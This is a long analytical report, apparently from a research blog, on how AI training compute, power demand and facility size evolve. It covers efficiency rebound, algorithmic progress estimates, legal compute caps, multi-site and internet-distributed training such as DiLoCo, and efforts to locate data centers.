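The largest developers have so far grown faster than the chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity had been quadrupling each year while the world's tripled. If the two companies started with a combined 20% and grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's capacity kept tripling, they would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they could grow little faster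 than total production.

Growth in power demand would slow but not stop. Quarterly sales of AI computing capacity are rising 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, so the power needed for each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold for the record site.

A limited supply of memory could also stop savings from being spent on larger training runs. Federal Reserve (2026) research describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor, as an increasingly binding constraint. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's supply of the main type of computer memory and most of the high-bandwidth kind. If factories can supply memory for only a fixed number of systems, more energy-efficient processors won't let developers install more systems. Sites would then keep the energy savings, with a rebound close to zero.

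Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand grows about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a given model grows 3.4-fold. The gap is probably smaller than these rates suggest, because many of the extra tokens may come from small, cheap models. Chip designs are also getting better at producing tokens. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

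Chip rental prices rise when chips are scarce and fall when there are too few customers, so the 30% increase in 2026 points to limited supply. A more specific sign would be if the leading developers' computing capacity grew no faster than the world's. Even then, they could expand their largest runs by taking chips from other work, since a developer with 1.9 GW may need only a few hundred megawatts for its final training run.

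### Efficiency gains that help only small models

Some savings, such as those from copying a stronger model by distillation, don't apply to the largest training runs. Neither would savings from a new chip with too little memory for large models. Such advances wouldn't directly change the size of a frontier facility, because its owner would have no savings to spend.

The indirect effect could be larger. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run and earns $200 million a month from the model, after running costs, until competitors can offer a copy. The developer needs five months to recover the cost. If competitors take eight months, the run is profitable, but if they take three, the developer loses $400 million and has less reason to pay for a larger run next time.

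Copying happens on a large scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, which fits MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs. Z.ai's lower share doesn't fit this pattern, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

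So far, copying hasn't removed the reward for being first. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, despite cheap open models, and prices of flagship models have held up far better than those of economy models. Developers can also distill their own models. A company might do one very large training run, never sell the resulting model, and use it to teach smaller models that are cheap to run. Better distillation would then make the large run more valuable.

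The premium that customers pay for the newest model would show which effect was stronger. If that premium disappeared within weeks of each release and developers then postponed their next large runs, copying would be the likely cause.

### Laws or treaties cap training

A legal cap could shrink the frontier facility, but only if it limited the right quantity, such as a run's training compute. Every gain in compute per watt would then reduce the power needed for the largest legal run, and the rebound for that run would be zero. The earlier example, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 116 days, takes 25 MW on average. With efficiency improving by 40% a year, the same run would take less than 5 MW after five years. A treaty limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as in MIRI's draft, would cut the example's average power to 0.25 MW at once.

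A cap on a site's power would work like a fixed grid connection, and efficiency gains would go into larger models. Wiesner and colleagues favor limiting the total energy available to data centers, which would stop power use from growing but let computation increase.

They also suggest taxes high enough to cover environmental costs. Electricity makes up only about 7% of a site's cost, so a tax would have to raise its price about 15-fold to halve the power of the largest site a developer could afford on a fixed budget. A tax on chips would have more effect because chips cost much more.

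MIRI's treaty and the limits that Wiesner and colleagues want are still proposals. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it doesn't prohibit those runs. Competition is an obstacle to voluntary limits. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing makes clear that the company would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

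## How fast does the facility needed for a fixed capability shrink?

Under a legal cap on training compute, better chips alone would cut the power of the largest permitted run by about 29% a year. The facility needed for a fixed capability shrinks faster, because developers also find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the length of the run stays the same, the power identity gives:

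**power after t years = original power ÷ (a × h)<sup>t</sup>**

Here a is the factor by which the training compute needed falls each year, and h is the factor by which compute per watt rises each year. Epoch AI has put a at roughly 3 for pre-training and h at 1.4. At those rates, the power needed falls about 4.2-fold a year.

### From 20 MW to 15 kW

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and drew 19 MW, while EPRI estimates 22 MW. *Musings on LLMs* (Farrow, 2025) cites leaked data saying that the run used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90–100 days. A server with eight A100s uses 6.5 kW, so 3,125 servers would have drawn about 20 MW. The leaked data also match Epoch AI's compute estimate if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. OpenAI hasn't published these figures, so the estimates may all come from the same leak.

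Starting from 20 MW and a 95-day run, the two rates give:

| Years after the original run | Training compute needed | Average power over 95 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 MW |
| 1 | 7.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.8 MW |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 MW |
| 3 | 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 270 kW |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 64 kW |
| 5 | 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 15 kW |

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found that a server with eight H100s drew at most 8.4 kW during training, though it was rated at 10.2 kW. Two such servers would use slightly more than the 15 kW in the last row but couldn't finish the run in 95 days, because the table is based on chips continuing to improve. Finishing in that time with H100s at 40% utilization would take about 26 chips and around 30 kW.

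The hardware rate looks sound for this period. An H100 server is rated at about twice as much arithmetic per watt as an A100 server, and Nvidia introduced the two chips two years apart, which implies a 1.4-fold improvement a year.

In this calculation, better algorithms cut the power needed for a fixed capability 27-fold over three years, while better chips cut it only 2.7-fold. A sudden hundredfold gain in a whole site's compute per watt would equal about 3.2 years of the combined trend. If only the processor improved, power would fall at most 2.3-fold, which equals about seven months of the trend.

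Meanwhile, the largest sites have far more capacity than training GPT-4 required. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do about 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

### Two real runs

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 57 days of continuous use. EPRI puts the power draw at 3 MW. Using the same energy over 95 days would require an average of 1.8 MW.

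A smaller example is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. According to OpenAI's model card, training it took about 0.21 million H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.26 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour. At that rate, training gpt-oss-20b took about 265 megawatt-hours, an average of 0.12 MW over 95 days.

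| Model | Time since GPT-4's training | Estimated power over 95 days | Power predicted by the 4.2-fold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 2.3 years | 1.8 MW | 0.7 MW |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 3 years | 0.12 MW | 0.27 MW |

If both models were exactly as capable as GPT-4, the power needed would have fallen 2.8-fold a year by the first comparison and 5.6-fold by the second. Neither match is exact. DeepSeek-V3 equaled or beat Llama 3 405B, which is newer and stronger than the original GPT-4. A smaller run would probably have been enough to match GPT-4, so the 2.8-fold estimate is probably too low.

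The figure from gpt-oss-20b could be too high. The model outscores the original GPT-4 on hard mathematics and science questions, but it is a reasoning model, so some of its ability comes from extra computation each time someone uses it. It may also have learned from OpenAI's larger models. A comparison with GPT-3 gives a lower rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates that gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It derives algorithmic progress of 2–5× a year from this comparison and the scores of other GPT models.

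These cases make a fall from 20 MW to a few hundred kilowatts in three years believable. They provide weaker support for the 15 kW figure for 2027, which depends on both trends continuing.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, training data and date to explain how well it predicted text. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

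That method assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. The study also covers only pre-training, so it excludes the post-training gains that made reasoning models possible.

Later estimates based on test scores are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one capability scale and estimates about 9× a year for the most efficient models, with a range of 3–40×.

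Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, measured something closer to how fast the facility for a fixed capability shrinks. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, he identified the first model to reach that score and the later models that reached it with less training compute than any before. He then calculated how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across scores was 16× a year, and an average using his own weights was about 60×. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000×.

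Such estimates depend heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used about a tenth of the compute. If that pace continued, the compute needed would fall 250-fold in a year. A critic of Scher's analysis suspected that a few inefficient models like Llama had produced the high result. When Scher removed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, but forecast that within a year of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's release in September 2025, someone would match its score with about one-thirteenth of the compute.

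Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2–50×. The range matters enormously once it compounds:

| Yearly reduction in training compute | Power after 3 years | Power after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.9 MW | 116 kW |
| 3× | 270 kW | 15 kW |
| 10× | 7 kW | 37 W |
| 50× | 58 W | 0.01 W |

The bottom right figure is absurd, since it implies that a GPT-4-class model could be trained on a hundredth of a watt in 2027. Very high rates may hold for the first months after a model appears, while its rivals catch up, but they can't continue for years from the same starting point. The 10× rate already looks too fast for GPT-4. Training gpt-oss-20b took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, 70 times less compute than GPT-4, whereas the 10× rate implies 1,000 times less. An even smaller model may have matched GPT-4 by then, but it would have needed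 to use 14 times less compute than gpt-oss-20b to fit that rate.

Even a temporary burst of faster progress is serious for regulators. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, MIRI, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by 3× to 60× a year. At 20×, Scher's best guess for the coming year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below one chip in 11 months. At 3×, it would have to do so during the third year.

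### Who gets the gains

A single rate also hides large differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effect of training compute on scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from progress shared by all developers and from advantages specific to one company.

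Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in the data. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the reduction is roughly 3.5× a year, close to the older estimate. But some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

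The smallest run that reached a fixed score therefore shrank much faster than it would have through shared progress alone. To score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, the major developers needed about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in January 2023 and 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> about two years later, a 50-fold drop. One H100 at 40% utilization could do the later run in about ten weeks. If small developers are included, the drop is almost 8,000-fold.

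Mertens and colleagues attribute the major developers' gains about equally to shared progress and to proprietary techniques. The 3.5× rate better describes someone who has only published methods. A company with its own techniques, or a government that had stolen them, could need a much smaller facility. This advantage may not last, because employees move between companies and methods leak.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

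Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023. They trained small models with and without popular innovations and measured the compute needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale.

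They then compared transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to the compute of a large 2023 run gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from only two changes, the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total gain might have been only 20-fold.

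This could slow the shrinkage of the fixed-capability facility in two ways. New methods may stop helping as the run gets smaller, although even the five-year figure in the GPT-4 example, 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, is far above the scale of these experiments. More seriously, GPT-4 was already a transformer, so the 20 MW starting figure includes the gain from that architecture. The later innovations that Gundlach and colleagues count toward progress give a constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer, with no yearly growth.

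A threefold rate after 2022 would therefore need other sources. Epoch AI thinks better training data is probably the main one. Developers now filter their data heavily and use existing models to write more of it. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data or post-training. Their experiments also stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so their results for large runs are extrapolated across four or five orders of magnitude. Models have also kept improving recently without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain.

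### High scores and narrow skills

A small model can match a large one's test scores without matching its other abilities. Scher's data includes EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a 2025 model that scored in the same band as Llama 3.1 405B had a year earlier, though Llama has more than 300 times as many parameters. The smaller model is probably much less accurate on obscure subjects and performs worse on unfamiliar tasks.

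Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, and test questions can leak into the training data. Mertens and colleagues found signs of such targeting when they repeated their analysis on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Epoch AI makes only a small downward adjustment for this problem, because models carry some of their skill over to new tasks.

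The facility needed to reproduce all of GPT-4's abilities probably shrinks more slowly than the test scores suggest. A facility needed only for a single skill that a developer can target could shrink faster.

### What the final run leaves out

All these figures cover only the final run. Based on the shares that Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, total research compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final run. To do all of that work in the same 95 days, a developer would need a site of 1.2–2.8 MW instead of the 270 kW in the example. At 270 kW, the whole program would take 14 months to 2.7 years.

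This multiplier is based on spending, not operations. It may be too high for someone copying a known capability, who could skip many failed experiments, especially if the original developer had published its method. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes from the two Chinese companies' spending that companies that borrow ideas still need to run experiments.

Distillation also uses compute that the usual estimates leave out, because they count only the smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. But it learned from BERT, which had to be trained first, so training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Part of the measured progress therefore reflects work done in another facility.

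A small developer can still benefit from that work if it can download a strong model or buy access to one. But a small facility is enough for a distilled model only because somebody else built a large one, and distillation can't take the developer beyond what the larger models can do.

### Trading time for power

A developer can also use a smaller site by training for longer. Stretching the 270 kW run from 95 days to a year would reduce the power it needs to 70 kW.

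As with frontier runs, though, waiting for better chips and methods can be quicker. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of power, and the run would take D years with today's chips and algorithms. If it waits w years before starting, it finishes after

**w + D ÷ 4.2<sup>w</sup>** years.

Waiting briefly before starting a run makes it finish sooner if the run's length, D, is more than 1 ÷ ln 4.2, which is 0.7 years, or about eight months. A developer that can't replace its chips benefits only from better algorithms, so waiting helps it only if the run would take more than about 11 months. Stretching the run from 95 days to eight months cuts the example site's power to around 100 kW. A longer run would need less power, but the developer would finish sooner by waiting and using the same 100 kW later.

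Memory also limits how small the cluster can be. Peter Barnett estimates that the parameters of the leading open models take up around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and training requires storing several other values for each parameter. It would be hard to train such a model on a cluster that small, however long it ran, although a model that only had to match GPT-4 could be much smaller.

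### Why the 13-fold fall in AI prices is a different figure

Across five tests in mathematics, science and games, the cost of getting an AI model to reach a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

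The cost of using a finished model can fall even as training gets more expensive. For example, training a small model on far more data than usual takes more compute, but each answer then costs less.

Prices also depend on competition. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new score initially fell 75-fold a year, but two years later it was falling only 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until rivals catch up.

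When adjusted for competition and cheaper hardware, the price trend looks much like the training trend. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, they then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year for algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise finds that the hardware-adjusted rate for using models is close to the rate for pre-training.

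Multiplying the 13-fold figure by 1.4 would therefore count better hardware twice. Even without that multiplication, replacing 4.2 with 13 would lower the estimated power for the GPT-4-class run after three years from 270 kW to 9 kW.

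## Does training across several sites make each site smaller?

These power estimates all assume that a training run happens at one site. A developer who divides the run among several sites needs less power at each, but the chips then have to exchange results over longer distances. The largest companies connect huge campuses with dedicated fiber-optic cable. Smaller groups use training methods that need so little communication that they work over ordinary internet connections.

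### What distance costs

Training uses data parallelism, in which many groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different parts of a batch of data at each step. Each group calculates a gradient, which lists the best small adjustment to every parameter. The groups then average their gradients, make the same adjustment and start the next step.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers also split each copy across several. They can put successive layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism) or divide the calculations within a layer (tensor parallelism). Tensor parallelism needs the most communication, so developers usually keep it inside a single server. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. An internet connection of a few hundred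 megabits per second is about a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

Signals in fiber take about 5 microseconds per kilometer. If chips 1,000 km apart had to exchange results at every layer of a 100-layer model, travel time alone would add half a second to each pass through the model. If they average gradients only once per step, travel time adds about 10 milliseconds to a step that lasts several seconds. Developers who train across distant sites therefore usually give each site a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.

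DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, so a gradient with 16 bits per parameter contains 10.7 trillion bits. Its training run took about 235,000 steps in 57 days, or one every 21 seconds. Two sites would need a link of about 10 terabits per second (Tbps) to exchange gradients in less than 5% of that time. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, one pair of optical fibers carries about 51 Tbps, which would be enough.

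A home internet connection would be far too slow for the same job. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second and 32-bit gradients, each step would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

Conventional training also makes every chip wait for the slowest one. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Avraham and colleagues. Long-distance links add things that can fail.

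### Very large campuses joined by fiber

Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, though the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Google also divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Epoch AI guesses that it used two to four buildings with a total of 20–200 MW, possibly on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI's database usually counts buildings within 10 km of each other as one data center, so by that definition the run may have used only one site. In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

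Microsoft has built the clearest example of a permanent link. Its Fairwater site in Atlanta, which began operating in October 2025, connects directly to its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles, which a signal in fiber covers in about 6 milliseconds. TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber to its AI network in a year.

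Microsoft's Alistair Speirs calls this "a network of sites supporting that one job" in a company blog post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*. Microsoft's technical account, *Infinite scale* (2025), describes something more modest, a system that assigns pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production to whichever site has free chips. One site could then train a model while the other generated practice material for it, which takes much less communication between sites than training a single copy of the model across both.

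Both Fairwater sites are large. Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power and cost $24.1 billion, and the Wisconsin site is the largest now under construction. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on "scale-across" networking, which joins data centers in different regions, because the biggest clusters are outgrowing the power and cooling of single sites.

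### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out what a run far beyond any single site would require. It chose 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one. A ring of fiber 4,800 km long connects them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. With 10 GW, the sites can power about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs. At 30% utilization, these do 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in 100 days, about 100 times as many as Grok 4's training took.
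2. The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for any one token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
3. Each step processes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds.
4. A gradient contains about 1.1 quadrillion bits. Links of 6,000 Tbps send it around the ring in about 190 milliseconds, and travel time adds 24 milliseconds.
5. The exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of a step. Even if no chip does any useful work in the meantime, the 100-day run gets no more than five days longer.

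Each of those links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the computing equipment would cost another $150 billion.

The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens. If larger batches were not useful, the 10 GW run would need about 17 times as many steps, each lasting only 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange after each step would make the run about 80% longer. Faster links would help, but the signals' travel time alone would still add about 9%. Developers could avoid part of the delay by sending some gradients while the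 chips calculate others. The study also treats the whole run as pre-training, the hardest kind of training to divide among sites, although a real developer would probably spend much of the computation on reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A single campus simplifies training and avoids the need for permits in many states. It also lets developers adopt a future training method that needs more communication. The developer Crusoe, for instance, designed a 1.8 GW data center in Wyoming so it could grow to 10 GW.

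At around 10 GW, several sites start to be easier to power than one. The highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, because they could more easily find new customers for several smaller connections. Epoch AI therefore expects training above 10 GW to use networks of sites with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

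### Inner and outer loops

Google DeepMind researchers took a different approach to distance in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for "distributed low-communication" training. Groups of chips average their progress only once in many steps. The method has two loops:

- **Inner loop.** Every group starts from the same parameters and trains alone on its own data for H steps, using an ordinary training algorithm.
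- **Outer loop.** Each group then works out how far its parameters have moved. The groups average these movements, use the average to update the shared model, and begin the next inner loop from there.

With M groups, the average movement is:

**Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (θ<sub>start</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)**

Here θ<sub>start</sub> is the shared parameters at the start of the round and θ<sub>m</sub> is group m's parameters at the end of it. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The movements are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so simple averaging sets the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which pushes a parameter further if it moved in the same direction in earlier rounds, and this worked better than simple averaging.

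With H = 500, the groups exchange data 500 times less often. For a run like DeepSeek-V3's, the bandwidth needed between groups could fall from 10 Tbps to about 20 gigabits per second (Gbps), or to about 1 Gbps if the transfer ran in the background during training. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of performance.

The loss grows with the number of groups because each one drifts from the others between exchanges. From the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI concludes that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. Naively extending that trend gives a factor of 6 for 10,000 groups and about 1.8 for the 23 sites in the 10 GW study. A developer with $240 billion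 of data centers and equipment would much rather pay $410 million for fiber than almost double the computation.

Newer results suggest the loss can be smaller. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the model into 24 fragments and exchange one at every step while training continues. A central program merges the updates without waiting for groups that have fallen behind. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones.

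*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that its training method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth instead of 198 Gbps in simulations with eight data centers. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over 2–5 Gbps links, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. These models are small, and nobody has published a comparable test at frontier scale.

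Google has reasons to use low-communication training even within one campus. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, a chip fails every 26 seconds on average. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, a conventional system that could drop and restore failed chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for eight decoupled groups. The groups can also use different generations of chips. A developer might therefore adopt the method without making any of its sites smaller.

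### The largest runs over the internet

Several small companies have used low-communication methods to train models on computers owned by different people. The table compares each run's estimated training compute with the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. The estimates for these runs use a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Grok 4 used |
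|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8,000 times as much |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 19,000 times as much |
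| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 760,000 times as much |

Covenant-72B used the most computation of the five. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each participant alternated between training alone for 20 minutes and exchanging results for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Participants sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and rounded those to 2 bits, which cut the data by a factor of 146. They carried whatever they left out over to later rounds. If the chips used as much power as the B200s at Colossus 1, 20 participants with eight chips each drew about 0.3 MW in total.

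The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took almost twice as much computation to train. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it looks old-fashioned now. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations used to train it should have been roughly enough to match GPT-4 by the time it was trained. Llama 2 70B was well short of GPT-4, so the project had probably not caught up with the best training methods.

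Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B split the model across participants, so none has to hold all of it. For Pluralis-8B, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, joined and left over 40 days. Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63% as efficient as a centralized run on H100s. Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table, but its developers stopped training after two days on 48 older A100 chips because of the cost. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents the run as a demonstration of the system and estimates that it trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one data center.

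According to Epoch AI, the computation used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. The 2026 runs in the table fall well short of the 20-fold pace, since Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience 40B.

Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically feasible and that the harder problem is collecting enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, as many as GPT-4's training took. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's could do about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that internet projects will reach the frontier this decade, partly because companies with enough money for frontier training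 can build more efficient data centers instead.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because most of the chips only generate answers and can work with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with the help of more than 800 machines. The machines generating answers did four times as much computation as those updating the model. If a 1 GW run split its computation the same way and was equally efficient throughout, only 200 MW would need to be at the site that updates the model.

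### Total power and the largest site

The number of sites a run needs is its total power divided by the power available at each site. Low-communication training needs more sites than that, because the loss from dividing the work requires extra computation. If eight groups need 1.5 times the computation and the trend continues, N groups need N<sup>0.195</sup> times as much. The third column includes this loss, with one group per site:

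| Power of each site | Sites for a 1 GW run, fully synchronized | Sites for a 1 GW run, DiLoCo | Sites for a 10 GW run, fully synchronized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 500 MW | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 250 MW | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| 100 MW | 10 | 18 | 100 |
| 10 MW | 100 | about 300 | 1,000 |

The estimates in the DiLoCo column are probably too pessimistic for small numbers of sites, given Google's results with eight groups. Those for hundreds of sites are extrapolated far beyond the experiments.

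The argument that cheaper computation keeps frontier training in huge data centers assumed that developers concentrate a run in one place. If they split it across several sites, a strong rebound no longer implies a large site. Suppose a 1 GW run takes place on one campus, and then compute per watt doubles. The developer responds by training with four times as much computation, which takes 2 GW, but divides the run among four 500 MW sites. Total power has doubled when it could have halved, a rebound of 300%. Yet each site uses half as much power as the original campus, the same amount a single site would have used without any rebound.

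Similarly, the sites in the 10 GW study would average 435 MW, about a third of the total power of Amazon's New Carlisle data center today, but together they would support a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's.

Developers have not used multi-site training to build smaller sites. Microsoft's linked campuses are among the largest anywhere, and the network combines their capacity. A company that can get a gigawatt in one place gains little from splitting it across ten sites, each with its own permits, construction crews and grid connection. Where local power runs out, though, a fiber link to another site lets a training run grow beyond what one campus can support.

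Training across several sites makes the largest site a less reliable guide to the size of the largest training run. The power of the largest site may grow more slowly through 2028, but growth in training runs would not necessarily slow too. If the Wisconsin site reaches its expected 2,263 MW and Atlanta stays at 636 MW, Microsoft could put about 2,900 MW into one run, 28% more than the largest known site could supply alone.

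## Can a small training facility be found, and how much would it matter?

Researchers using mostly public sources have located nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's database covered 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch estimated that it covered 44%, across 86 sites, in September 2026 and 46% by December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79% for the latest figure.

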